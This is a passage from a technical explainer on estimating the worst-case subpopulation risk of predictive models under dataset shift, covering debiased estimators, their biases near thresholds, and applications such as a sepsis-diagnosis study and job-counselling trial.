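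A more practical danger is that all three published algorithms allow the threshold to be taken from the cases that trained the learned function, the mistake described earlier. Refitting reduces the resulting error but doesn't eliminate it. In the random-forest example, the fixed-threshold estimate is about 0.74 instead of 0.30. Refitting leaves almost no correction, so the estimate is close to the plug-in, which would be 0.476 if the forest's predictions for new cases had a noise standard deviation of 0.10. The theorems don't cover this situation because they assume an accurate threshold.

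## What the correction does not remove

The correction uses observed losses to adjust the estimate, but it doesn't change which cases $\hat\mu$ selected. If $\hat\mu$ ranks cases badly, the debiased estimate accurately measures the loss of the wrong subpopulation. That loss can't exceed the loss of the worst subpopulation of the same size, so the resulting error always makes the model look safer than it is.

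### Why ranking errors lower the estimate

Suppose the learned threshold selects a fraction $\alpha$ of the population. The weights $\hat\tau$ then lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and average 1, which makes them one of the permitted reweightings. The expected debiased estimate therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau\,\mu^*]\;\le\;\sup_Q\,\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}[\mu^*(Z)]=W_\alpha.$$

This holds for any $\hat\mu$, however poor. In the normal example, the average loss is 0.30 and the true $W_{0.1}$ is 0.476. A regression that ranks cases at random gives a debiased estimate of 0.30 on average, and one that ranks them backwards gives 0.124. If the estimate is no higher than the average loss, the regression has therefore not identified a weakness, but there may still be one.

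A correction close to zero does not mean the estimate is accurate either. With the best predictor from noisy values, described earlier, the plug-in and debiased estimates match, but both are 0.052 too low.

Kallus proves a version of this result for treatment effects and calls it double validity. The estimator also uses an outcome regression and the probability of treatment. Even if the learned effects converge to the wrong function and one of these two functions is also wrong, the estimate is at least as high as the true worst-case effect, apart from an error that vanishes as the sample grows. In a randomised trial the probability of treatment is known, so a researcher can set the outcome regression to zero, fit the effects with a simple linear model and still get a valid bound.

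Poor ranking makes the result look too favourable in both settings, although the inequality changes sign because low effects are bad and high losses are bad. A researcher can still demonstrate harm, because if the estimated worst-case effect is clearly negative, the true one is at least as bad. But an evaluator could certify a model whose true worst-case risk is too high, because an estimate below the acceptable level shows only that the model is acceptable on the subpopulation the regression found.

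The lower end of a confidence interval is therefore more reliable than the upper end. Suppose the regression in the normal example has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the evaluator has 10,000 cases. The debiased estimate averages 0.424 with a standard error of 0.016, so a typical 95% interval runs from 0.393 to 0.455. Such intervals contain the true value of 0.476 only about one time in ten, but their lower end is still a valid lower limit.

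### A study that demonstrates harm

Kallus applies the method to a large randomised experiment in which Behaghel and colleagues compared job-counselling programmes for unemployed people in France. A hypothetical switch from privately run to publicly run counselling would raise the share of people back in work within six months by 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. A policymaker might accept that result, particularly if the public programme were cheaper.

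The average effect is still negative, at 90% confidence, for a subpopulation of about 56%. Kallus defined subpopulations by all the characteristics recorded before the experiment, including age, education, work experience and salary target, and fitted the effects with a linear regression. A linear model surely misranks some people, but double validity means that these errors can only have made the analysis understate the harm.

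A subpopulation with a negative average effect can include many people whom the switch would not affect and some whom it would help, so the finding does not mean that the switch would harm 56% of job seekers. Each person either finds work within six months or does not, so an individual effect can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the average effect really is 1.22 percentage points, the switch can therefore harm at most 49.4% of people. The 90% confidence applies to each subpopulation size separately. Kallus examined a hundred sizes, so confidence in one picked for its negative result may be somewhat lower.

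With only four characteristics (age, leaving school early, African origin and living in the Paris region), the same analysis shows no significant harm. If those had been the only data, a policymaker might have taken the result as evidence that the switch was safe for everyone.

### Gaps and ties at the threshold

The usual confidence intervals assume that the conditional loss has a positive, bounded density at the threshold. The upper bound keeps the bias second-order, and the positive density ensures that only one threshold is optimal.

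Discrete attributes can violate both requirements. In the example of four equal groups with error rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, every threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 is optimal at $\alpha=0.5$. Worst-case risk then responds differently to increases and decreases in a group's size. If the third group grows by one percentage point at the expense of the second, $W_{0.5}$ stays at 0.45. If it shrinks by one point, cases from the second group fill the gap, and $W_{0.5}$ falls by 0.002. A normal approximation cannot describe this asymmetry. Kallus points out that only finitely many subpopulation sizes have this problem, so a slightly different $\alpha$ avoids it.

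At $\alpha=0.4$ the worst subpopulation includes only three fifths of the third group, but selecting every case at or above the threshold includes the whole group. The noise that Subbaswamy and colleagues add to the predictions solves this by splitting the group at random. If the noise is uniform between 0 and $\epsilon$, the group's predictions spread from 0.3 to $0.3+\epsilon$. The threshold then falls two fifths of the way up that range, leaving three fifths of the group above it. An evaluator could avoid the randomness by giving every case in the group three fifths of the full weight.

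Neither remedy helps when different groups have the same loss at the threshold and only some of them fit into the worst subpopulation. With two groups of equal size and $\alpha=0.5$, the worst-case risk is the larger of the two groups' error rates. If the rates are equal, raising either one raises the worst-case risk, but lowering either one leaves it unchanged. The worst-case risk therefore has no derivative at that point.

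Statisticians call an estimator regular if its large-sample distribution around the true value stays the same when the population changes by an amount too small to detect reliably. *Adaptive Estimation of Aggregated Values of Conditional Linear Programs* (Khandamiryan and Semenova, 2023) cites Hirano and Porter (2012) as showing that no regular estimator exists for targets with such kinks, so debiasing cannot produce one.

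To see why, suppose each of two groups has 5,000 cases and the evaluator uses five-fold cross-fitting. If both error rates are 0.30, it doesn't matter which group the evaluator picks, and the estimate is unbiased. If the rates are 0.295 and 0.305, the evaluator picks the worse group about 84% of the time, and the estimate is 0.0016 too low on average. So the bias depends on a difference that the data can barely detect. The bias here is only a quarter of a standard error, but it can be far larger with many small groups. In the earlier example of 20 groups with 50 cases each, sample splitting gave 13.8% when the true worst rate was 20%.

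### Margin conditions

A kink causes no trouble if hardly any cases lie near it. *Aggregated Intersection Bounds and Aggregated Minimax Values* (Semenova, 2023) studies targets that average the smallest of several functions over a population. The minimum has a kink wherever two functions cross, but averaging smooths it if crossings have probability zero. To first order, the estimator then performs as well as if the researcher knew which function was smallest for each person. The dual formula has a similar structure, because $(\mu^*-\eta)_+$ is the larger of $\mu^*-\eta$ and 0, with a kink where the conditional loss equals the threshold.

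Khandamiryan and Semenova (latest version June 2026) extend this theory to conditional linear programs. A linear program finds the highest or lowest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, and in a conditional one the constraints depend on a person's characteristics. Their main example is a welfare reform in Connecticut. They want to know what share of women reduced their earnings to qualify for benefits, but nobody observes the same woman under both sets of rules. The data therefore give only bounds on this share, and the linear program computes them for each set of characteristics.

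Their estimator has a normal distribution in large samples under a margin condition, which requires that the share of people within a distance $t$ of a tie be at most proportional to $t$. The matching condition for worst-case risk is

$$P\big(|\mu^*(Z)-\eta^*|\le t\big)\le B_f\,t\quad\text{for small }t,$$

where $B_f$ is a constant. It follows from a bounded density. The match with worst-case risk is not exact, since worst-case risk uses one threshold for the whole population, whereas their minimum is separate for each person.

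Continuous attributes make it plausible that ties have probability zero. The Connecticut data cover 4,641 women and include two years of earnings and benefit records, which Khandamiryan and Semenova rely on to rule out ties. An evaluator who knows only each patient's age band, sex and hospital cannot rule them out this way. Cross-fitting prevents overfitting but has no effect on ties. If ties have positive probability, the standard intervals are generally invalid, however accurate the regression is.

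A model that is equally good everywhere violates the margin condition completely, since every case sits at the threshold. The standard theory therefore fails for exactly the kind of model that an evaluator would most like to certify. The bias is nevertheless small for such a model, because there is little to miss. The next table varies the spread of the conditional loss in the normal example and keeps the regression noise at 0.10:

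| Spread of true conditional loss (SD) | True W_0.1 | Average debiased estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.335 | 0.307 | 0.028 |
| 0.05 | 0.388 | 0.339 | 0.049 |
| 0.10 | 0.476 | 0.424 | 0.051 |
| 0.15 | 0.563 | 0.519 | 0.044 |

The shortfall is largest when the real differences in loss are about four fifths as large as the noise. It shrinks when the differences are much larger, because the highest losses are then easier to identify, and also when they are much smaller, because misidentifying the highest losses then matters little.

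Khandamiryan and Semenova suggest that a cruder target may be better when the margin condition fails. A selection fixed in advance gives a looser bound, but it is more stable and can produce a narrower confidence interval. This advice does not apply to certification. In their problem the looser bound is still a valid upper bound, whereas a cruder selection of high-loss cases gives a lower figure for worst-case risk, which is valid only for demonstrating harm.

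### Smoothing the kink

Smoothing replaces the kink with a curve, which makes the target differentiable but slightly changes its value. For worst-case risk, one can replace $(u)_+$ in the dual formula with

$$\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta u}\big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the bend sharper. The curve lies above the original function, so the smoothed target is never below $W_\alpha$, which is the safer direction for certification. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=100$, smoothing raises the target by about 0.003 in the normal example and by 0.033 for a model that is equally good everywhere.

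Raising $\beta$ to 1,000 would reduce the second figure to 0.003, but the sharper bend would also make the estimate more sensitive to errors in $\hat\mu$. After debiasing, prediction errors of size $\delta$ can still lower the estimate by up to $\beta\delta^2/(8\alpha)$. For errors of 0.02 and $\beta=100$, that limit is 0.05, and it grows in proportion to $\beta$, so the evaluator has to trade one bias against the other.

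Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values*, study the related problem of deciding whom to treat. A treatment rule, like the worst subpopulation, depends on which side of a threshold each person falls. Even for simple rules, the usual estimate of the best rule can have a non-normal distribution, and the ordinary bootstrap fails. Liu and colleagues smooth the problem by replacing the 0–1 loss for wrong decisions with a strictly convex loss, which singles out one rule when several are equally good. Their normal approximation for the value of the best rule still relies on a margin condition.

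Some confidence intervals do not require differentiability. Liu and colleagues cite 2016 work in which Luedtke and van der Laan constructed such intervals for the value of the best treatment rule. This is consistent with Hirano and Porter's theorem, which rules out regular estimators but not every valid interval. The published estimators of worst-case risk do not use this approach.

### Very small subpopulations

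Both chance variation and ranking bias grow as $\alpha$ shrinks. The table uses the normal example with 10,000 cases and regression noise of 0.10:

| Subpopulation size α | Cases selected | True W_α | Average debiased estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.476 | 0.424 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.567 | 0.488 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.158 |

Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the variance scales with $1/\alpha^2$. In this example it grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$, because only a fraction $\alpha$ of the cases contribute to the correction. Even at this slower rate, the variance makes an estimate for the worst thousandth of cases nearly useless.

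Chance variation can also make the estimated worst-case risk fall as the subpopulation size $\alpha$ shrinks, although the true risk never does. Kallus sorts the estimates into the right order, which makes them more accurate but cannot recover a subpopulation that the regression missed.

The correction can undo the effect of regularisation if the smoothing preserved the ranking of cases, as in the example with halved deviations, but not if it merged a rare group with its neighbours. In an earlier example, the regression missed a group that makes up 5% of cases and has an error rate of 0.60, and it predicted 0.315 for everyone. Because the predictions are all tied, the 5% of cases selected as worst are a random sample, and their average loss is also about 0.315. The correction is therefore zero on average, and the estimate of $W_{0.05}$ stays at 0.315 instead of rising to 0.60.

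A better regression could find that group, since 8,000 training cases would contain 400 of its members. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population would have only eight. With an error rate of 0.60, it would typically show about five errors, but about 6% of ordinary groups of eight, with an error rate of 0.30, would show five or more by chance. Among a thousand combinations of attributes of that size, nearly 60 ordinary groups would look as bad as the one with the higher error rate. A regression that closely fit such small groups would mostly select noise, and one that smoothed their error rates would miss the group that is actually worse.

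### Upper limits in finite samples

A lower limit on worst-case risk requires almost no assumptions. Suppose an evaluator fixes a rule for selecting a subpopulation in advance and finds an error rate of 0.42 among 1,000 selected held-out cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded loss and any sample size, gives 95% confidence that the subpopulation's error rate is at least 0.38. The worst subpopulation of the same size has an error rate at least as high, so the same lower limit applies to it.

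Such weak assumptions give no useful upper limit. Suppose two populations have continuous attributes, so that no two cases share the same values. In the first, the model fails on each case with probability 0.3. In the second, each attribute value was independently assigned at random in advance, so that the model always fails at 30% of values and never fails at the rest. The two populations produce datasets that look exactly alike, but $W_{0.1}$ is 0.3 in the first and 1.0 in the second. An upper limit valid for the second population must therefore be 1.0 for nearly all datasets from the first. A tighter upper limit requires assuming that similar cases have similar losses, or something equivalent.

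Li and colleagues make such an assumption through the class of functions they use for the regression. For losses between 0 and $B$, they prove that the estimate $\hat\omega_{\alpha,k}$ from fold $k$ satisfies

$$|W_\alpha-\hat\omega_{\alpha,k}|\le\frac2\alpha\left(\sqrt{\big[\Delta_k(\hat\mu_k)-\Delta_k(\bar\mu)\big]_+}+\|\bar\mu-\mu^*\|_{L^2}+CB\Big(\frac{2K\log(2/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right)$$

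with probability at least $1-3\delta$. Here $\Delta_k$ is the mean squared error on the held-out fold, $\bar\mu$ is the best function in the class, $K$ is the number of folds, and $C$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The result does not require a density at the threshold, so it holds even with ties. Li and colleagues call it dimension-free because the number of attributes doesn't appear in it, and they present it as a source of valid upper confidence limits.

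The last term alone makes the bound uninformative at ordinary sample sizes. For $n=10{,}000$, five folds, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it equals

$$20\,CB\left(\frac{10\log 40}{10{,}000}\right)^{1/4}\approx4.9\,CB.$$

Worst-case risk can never exceed $B$, so the inequality guarantees nothing unless $C$ is below about 0.2. Even then, it holds with a probability of only 85% for each fold, and the guaranteed probability that it holds for all five is 25%. With $C=1$, the term would fall to $B$ at about 6 million cases and to a tenth of $B$ at about 59 billion.

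The other two terms are also difficult to control. The distance between $\bar\mu$ and $\mu^*$ is unobservable and may be large for a simple class such as linear functions. It may be small for a flexible class, but then the first term is hard to control. Li and colleagues suggest bounding that term by comparing $\hat\mu_k$ with the function in the class that best fits the held-out fold. A large neural network can fit the fold perfectly, so the difference becomes the entire prediction error of $\hat\mu_k$. With 0/1 losses in the normal example, this error is about 0.2 even if $\hat\mu_k$ is exact, because nobody can predict individual failures. The first term is then about 9.

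Another theorem by Li and colleagues has a faster rate but includes a term for the complexity of the regression class. Under the same conditions, its sampling term is about $0.43\,CB$, with another unspecified constant. For a class with a VC dimension of 100, a standard measure of flexibility, the complexity term adds roughly $2.3\,CB$. Both theorems show that the estimate converges when the regression is good enough, but at 10,000 cases neither gives an upper limit we could use to certify a model.

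## Shifts in one conditional distribution and other families of shift

A hospital that adopts a model may treat similar patients to the hospital that tested it, but order blood tests more often. If the evaluator lets every attribute shift, the worst subpopulation will mix changes in testing with changes in age and illness. When Subbaswamy and colleagues evaluated a real diagnostic model at a subpopulation size of 0.6, the worst subpopulation had a very different age distribution from the full data. To study changes in testing alone, the evaluator has to hold the patient population fixed.

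### Fixing part of the population

Let $S$ stand for the attributes that may shift and $F$ for those that keep their distribution. (The papers write $W$ and $Z$.) The data distribution factors into

$$P(F)\;P(S\mid F)\;P(\text{everything else}\mid S,F),$$

and only the middle factor changes. If a hospital starts testing more patients, the method assumes that their results will resemble those of similar patients who already had the test.

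The evaluator chooses what share $h(S,F)$ of each kind of case to include in the subpopulation:

$$W_\alpha^{S\mid F}=\sup_{0\le h\le 1}\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(S,F)\,\mu^*(S,F)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[h(S,F)\mid F]=\alpha.$$

The constraint takes the same fraction $\alpha$ from every stratum, meaning every set of cases with the same $F$, so the distribution of $F$ stays as it was. The worst subpopulation now consists of the highest conditional losses within each stratum. In the dual formula, the single threshold becomes a function:

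$$W_\alpha^{S\mid F}=\min_{\eta(\cdot)}\mathbb{E}\Big[\eta(F)+\frac1\alpha\big(\mu^*(S,F)-\eta(F)\big)_+\Big].$$

The best $\eta(F)$ is the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the conditional loss among cases with that value of $F$.

Suppose the four equal groups are young untested, young tested, old untested and old tested patients, with error rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. If both age and testing can shift, the worst half of the population is all the old patients, and $W_{0.5}$ is 0.45. With age fixed, the worst half of each age group is its tested patients, and the worst-case risk is the average of 0.2 and 0.6, which is 0.4. The dual formula gives this value with thresholds of 0.1 for the young and 0.3 for the old, whereas a single threshold for both ages gives at least 0.45. Fixing some attributes can therefore lower worst-case risk but never raise it.

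At $\alpha=0.25$, the worst-case expected loss with age fixed is still 0.4, because everyone in the worst subpopulation already has the test. If age could also shift, it would be 0.6.

### The extra regression

As before, the evaluator first learns $\hat\mu(S,F)$ from the observed losses. The new step is to learn $\hat\eta(F)$ by quantile regression, which fits a quantile the way ordinary regression fits an average. Minimising the dual formula over $\eta$ is a quantile regression with the prediction $\hat\mu$ as its response variable, so $\hat\eta$ inherits the errors of the first regression and adds its own. When $F$ is empty, the evaluator only has to sort the predictions and take the required quantile.

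With both functions learned on the other folds, the debiased score of a held-out case is

$$\hat\eta(F_i)+\frac1\alpha\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu(S_i,F_i)\ge\hat\eta(F_i)\}\,\big(\ell_i-\hat\eta(F_i)\big).$$

Small errors in $\hat\eta$ have no first-order effect, for the same reason as with a single threshold. The remaining error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(\eta^*(F)\mid F)\,(\hat\eta(F)-\eta^*(F))^2\big],$$

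where $f$ is the density of the conditional loss within a stratum. This term is never negative. If the conditional loss varies within every stratum as in the normal example, threshold errors of about 0.05 raise $W_{0.1}$ by about 0.02. Errors of that size are unlikely for one threshold estimated from thousands of cases, but quite possible for a function of ten attributes. In the extreme, a quantile regression that smooths $\hat\eta$ into a constant gives 0.45 in the four-group example instead of 0.4.

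The direction of the remaining bias is therefore less predictable than before. Ranking cases wrongly within a stratum still lowers the estimate, but wrong thresholds raise it because they select too many cases from some strata and too few from others. An evaluator who wants a trustworthy lower limit should check that, in each broad stratum, roughly a fraction $\alpha$ of the held-out cases exceeds the threshold.

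### When the shift is a change of policy

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a shift in $P(S\mid F)$ for a single variable $S$ can be correctly read as the effect of a new policy, such as a rule to test more patients, if $F$ contains all the variables that $S$ does not influence and no hidden variable affects two or more of the recorded ones. $F$ can include variables that don't affect $S$, as long as they come before $S$ in the causal order. If there are hidden common causes, $F$ must contain the variables linked to $S$ through them, along with the direct causes of $S$ and of those variables.

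When a shift in a conditional distribution leaves out a relevant variable, it can produce a population that no policy could create. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes a shift in test orders that holds disease status fixed but ignores age. If doctors test older patients more often, giving tested patients more weight also makes the population older, but changing who gets tested can't change patients' ages. The worst-case loss is still valid for the reweighted population, but it doesn't describe the effect of a change in testing.

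### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data covered 278,947 emergency encounters over four years at Hospital A, and 2.1% of them involved sepsis. The models used 17 features from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. The researchers kept 10,000 patients for evaluation, of whom about 210 would have had sepsis at that rate.

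In the experiment, test ordering could shift while disease status, age and sex were held fixed. Performance was measured with 0/1 loss. The conditional loss was estimated with kernel ridge regression, a flexible smooth regression, and the thresholds with a quantile regression that had a curve for age and separate patterns for sick and healthy patients. The estimation used ten folds.

To check the result, they took a standard random forest trained at Hospital A and measured its accuracy on 96,574 encounters at Hospital B, in the same health network. Doctors ordered tests of lactate, a blood marker, for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B. The estimated worst subpopulation matched Hospital B's ordering rate at a size of 0.39. Accuracy at Hospital B was lower than at Hospital A and roughly equal to the estimated worst-case accuracy at that size, well inside the 95% confidence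 interval.

The worst-case figure is a lower limit on accuracy, so the test was whether accuracy at Hospital B would fall below it. It did not, which is some evidence that the estimate was not far too optimistic. The close match is harder to interpret because the theory does not imply that Hospital B's testing policy is the worst of its size. The model's accuracy also fell only slightly as the ordering rate doubled, so several other values of $\alpha$ might have matched about as well.

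The hospitals also differed in ways that the analysis held fixed. Sepsis was more common at Hospital B (2.8%), and 39% of its patients were women, compared with 42% at Hospital A. The difference in sepsis rates alone would lower the accuracy of a model that never diagnosed sepsis by 0.7 percentage points. Matching the overall ordering rate also does not guarantee that Hospital B belongs to the family. At $\alpha=0.39$, test orders can become at most 2.6 times as common within any combination of disease status, age and sex. The overall rate rose 2.1-fold, but it may have risen more in some groups. Doctors presumably also look at vital signs, which were not in $F$, before ordering lactate. Testing the estimate at one hospital could have shown that it was bad, but can't establish that the method predicts accuracy elsewhere.

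The same curves served three other purposes:

- A second random forest, trained to be stable under changes in test ordering, did better on its own worst subpopulations than the standard model did on its own. The difference was significant only at sizes of 0.1 or less. With an ordering rate of 11%, such sizes would permit a hospital that tests nearly everyone.
- The standard model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA, a simple bedside warning score, on the standard model's own worst subpopulations at every size. This does not rule out other subpopulations where qSOFA does better, since the search looked for high loss and not for a large difference between the two.
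- In smaller worst subpopulations, the correlation between sepsis and test orders was weaker. The model therefore loses accuracy at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, which makes sense if it treats the order itself as a sign of illness.

### What other families require

Evaluators can describe plausible shifts in many other ways. Their choice changes what they have to learn from the data, and therefore which errors they have to worry about.

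| What may change | What the evaluator must learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of all attributes | Conditional loss, one threshold | Ranking errors hide weaknesses |
| S given F | Conditional loss, a threshold for each F | Second regression fitted to predictions |
| Everything, including labels | Nothing beyond the observed losses | Very pessimistic result |
| Odds of S given F, within set limits | Probability of S given F | Unstable weights, hard search |
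| Mix of attributes, at several subpopulation sizes | Conditional loss, several thresholds | High variance at the smallest sizes |
| The inputs themselves | Model's loss at altered inputs | Choosing a distance |
| Mix of inputs, with the target population known | Conditional loss, ratio of target to source frequencies | Outcomes may change too |

Estimating the worst-case expected loss under shifts of the whole joint distribution requires no regression, because the evaluator observes every loss. But as the four-group example showed, with 0/1 losses the result depends only on the average error and $\alpha$. Li and colleagues describe allowing the whole joint distribution to shift as the most conservative choice of attributes.

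### Parametric shifts

Thams and colleagues object that it is hard to choose a plausible size for a conditional subpopulation. In their simulated example, half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. A subpopulation of size $\alpha$ can make any value of $S$ up to $1/\alpha$ times as common within its stratum. When $\alpha$ is below 0.27, the share of healthy patients who are tested can therefore rise from 27% to 100%, and so can the share of sick patients who are not tested. The worst case is then an absurd policy of testing every healthy patient and no sick ones, even at a size like 0.2 that may sound moderate.

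Their alternative is to add a limited amount $\delta$ to the log-odds of $S$ given $F$. For example, adding 2 raises a testing rate from 27% to 73%. The amount can differ between sick and healthy patients, and several variables can shift at once. The evaluator then learns the probability of $S$ given $F$ and reweights the observed losses by the ratio of new to old probabilities, without having to estimate the conditional loss.

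Reweighting can give a few cases very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable. If the mean of a normally distributed attribute shifts by two standard deviations, the average squared weight is $e^4\approx55$, so 10,000 cases carry about as much information as 180 unweighted ones. Finding the worst $\delta$ is also difficult because the problem is non-convex. A search can stop at a local maximum, and no efficient algorithm is known in general.

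For small shifts, Thams and colleagues replace the loss with a second-order approximation. For one binary variable and the same $\delta$ for everyone, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{cov}(\ell,S\mid F)]+\frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cov}(\ell,(S-p(F))^2\mid F)\big],$$

where $p(F)$ is the probability that $S=1$. The first covariance measures whether losses are higher when $S=1$ among otherwise similar cases. To estimate it, the evaluator predicts both the loss and $S$ from $F$, multiplies the two prediction errors for each case, and averages the products. On held-out data, the bias of this average is the expected product of the two regressions' errors, so it is already second-order and needs no separate correction. The worst $\delta$ of limited length is then the solution of a quadratic problem that existing algorithms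 solve quickly.

The approximation becomes inaccurate for large shifts. In the example with young and old patients, the average loss is 0.30 and the approximation is $0.30+0.05\,\delta$. At $\delta=1$ it gives 0.350, close to the true 0.346. At $\delta=3$ it gives 0.45, which is more than the loss of 0.40 that would result if everyone had the test.

Thams and colleagues compared the two approaches on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces. The shifts changed how often attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick appeared, and were described by a vector of 31 parameters with length at most 2. Across 100 simulated validation sets, the classifier's accuracy before any shift averaged 91.2%.

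| Method of finding the shift | Estimated accuracy under it | True accuracy under it |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Reweighting | 82.1% | 88.9% |

The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96% of the simulations. Reweighting found milder shifts and greatly overstated their harm, which is another case of the winner's curse. When the researchers used reweighting only to evaluate the shift that the approximation had found, the average reweighting estimate was also 86.3%, so the error came from searching with a noisy estimate.

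Parametric shifts are easier to discuss with a doctor than a subpopulation size, but they still require judgement, because a total length of 2 across 31 parameters has no obvious meaning either. And if the parameters can't express the real change, the worst case within the family may be much too mild.

### Several subpopulation sizes at once

An evaluator who doesn't want to commit to one $\alpha$ can average $W_\alpha$ over several sizes. In the normal example, equal weights on the whole population and the worst tenth give $(0.300+0.476)/2=0.388$. The evaluator can use the same $\hat\mu$ for every size, debias each estimate and average the results.

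Li and colleagues connect these averages to coherent risk measures, which come from finance. A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- It never falls when every loss rises.
- Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk.
- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- The risk of a blend of two sets of losses is at most the same blend of their risks.

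Under mild technical conditions, every coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses is the highest in some set of averages over $\alpha$. It is also the worst expected loss over some set of shifted populations, so choosing a risk measure also means choosing which shifts to consider.

One example, higher-order CVaR, replaces the cap on reweighting with a limit on its average size. In the second-order version, the average squared weight can be at most $1/\alpha^2$. With four equal groups and $\alpha=0.5$, this limit is 4. The last group can then just become the whole population, because a weight of 4 on a quarter of cases has an average square of 4. The resulting risk is 0.6, compared with 0.45 for ordinary CVaR at the same $\alpha$. Such measures can include arbitrarily small subpopulations, whose losses are the hardest to estimate.

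### The smallest shift that breaks a model

Instead of fixing the size of the shift, an evaluator can fix an unacceptable loss $r$ and look for the smallest shift that reaches it. The robustness certificate does this with subpopulation size. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow two kinds of change, reweighting cases and altering their inputs, each with its own cost. If altering inputs is infinitely expensive and the cost of reweighting is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, the smallest shift is

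$$\sup_{h\ge0}\big\{hr-\log\mathbb{E}[e^{h\ell}]\big\}.$$

With individual 0/1 losses, raising the error rate from 0.30 to 0.45 requires a divergence of 0.05 for every classifier, whatever its weaknesses. If only the attributes may shift, $\mu^*$ replaces $\ell$, and the plug-in bias returns. When the conditional loss is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the smallest divergence that raises the expected loss to $r$ is $(r-m)^2/(2s^2)$. For the normal example and $r=0.45$, that is 1.125. Regression noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 halves it to 0.56, and a regression that halves every deviation from the mean quadruples it to 4.5. Because this divergence depends on the square of $s$, errors in the spread of the predictions affect it even more than they affect worst-case risk.

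Shifts that alter the inputs are not limited to cases that resemble the data. Under 0/1 loss, the amount a correctly classified case can add to the worst-case loss depends on its distance from the nearest input that the model gets wrong. The evaluator doesn't need to fit a regression, but must be able to compute the model's losses on new inputs and be confident that a changed input would keep its label. That assumption about labels is reasonable for small measurement errors in a blood test, but doubtful for a change that makes the patient clinically different.

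### Distances between populations

Evaluators might also choose the size of shift to guard against by measuring how far apart two past populations were. A common measure is optimal transport distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the plug-in estimate of this distance is too large when there are many variables. Two samples from the same population can look far apart because, with many variables, even their nearest points are distant from each other. The bias shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ cases and $d$ variables, so with ten variables, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. An evaluator who relied on these estimates would guard against much larger shifts than had occurred.

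Chen and Xia correct the estimate by splitting each sample in half. The distance between two halves of the same sample reflects only sampling noise. They subtract the squares of these distances from the squared distances between the two populations, then take the square root. In simulations with 70 variables, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true value.

They then use the distance to calculate an upper limit on a model's loss in a new population. In a test on 179 families of enzymes, the true errors mostly fell just below the limit. But the method also requires labelled cases from the new population, to measure how far the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. Anyone who has those cases could instead estimate the loss by averaging the model's losses on them. The limit is therefore more useful for explaining why a model failed than for predicting its loss before deployment.

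### A known target population

When unlabelled cases from the target population are available, the evaluator no longer has to search for the worst shift. Suppose the four groups will make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the target population. The expected loss is then 0.38. If the regression predicts 0.5 for the last group instead of 0.6, the plug-in estimate is 0.34. The correction is still a weighted average of prediction errors, but each group's weight is now the ratio of its target frequency to its source frequency. The last group's weight is $0.40/0.25=1.6$, so the correction is $1.6\times0.25\times0.1=0.04$, which brings the estimate back to 0.38.

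Ulichney and Coston derive an estimator of this kind that also handles missing labels. For example, a hospital knows a patient's lactate level only if a doctor ordered the test. The estimator divides each labelled case's weight by the probability that such a case has a label. The remaining bias depends on products of the errors in the conditional loss and in the weights. Because the method has no threshold, the root-mean-square error of each learned function only needs to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Estimating worst-case risk requires controlling the largest error or achieving a faster rate.

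The researchers tested the estimator on records from intensive care units across the United States. They evaluated a model trained at one hospital on data from three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In one experiment they used real patient data but simulated the outcomes and the missing labels, so they knew the true loss. The debiased estimator had the smallest bias at all three hospitals. Estimators that corrected for only the change in patients or only the missing labels could be badly wrong, and so could one that used weights without a regression. At the hospital with the oldest patients, the intervals were too wide to show which estimator had the lowest overall error.

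The true loss was unknown for real laboratory outcomes. For one heart marker, the loss measured at the original hospital was significantly below the debiased estimate at two of the three new hospitals, so someone relying on the original figure might have been too optimistic.

Ulichney and Coston also ran simulations that violated their assumptions. When a hidden variable affected both the outcome and the chance of having a label, every estimator became increasingly biased. The same happened when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed in the target population. An evaluator can't directly test for either problem with the data the method uses.

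## Comparing models, certifying robustness and planning the sample

Evaluators usually estimate worst-case risk to make a decision, such as choosing between models or judging whether one model is safe enough to use. Bias in the estimate can change either decision, and a small dataset may not support any decision.

### Why the bias may not cancel between models

Bias can distort a comparison between two models even when the evaluator applies the same regression method to both. The regression has to learn a different conditional loss for each model, and one may be much harder to learn than the other.

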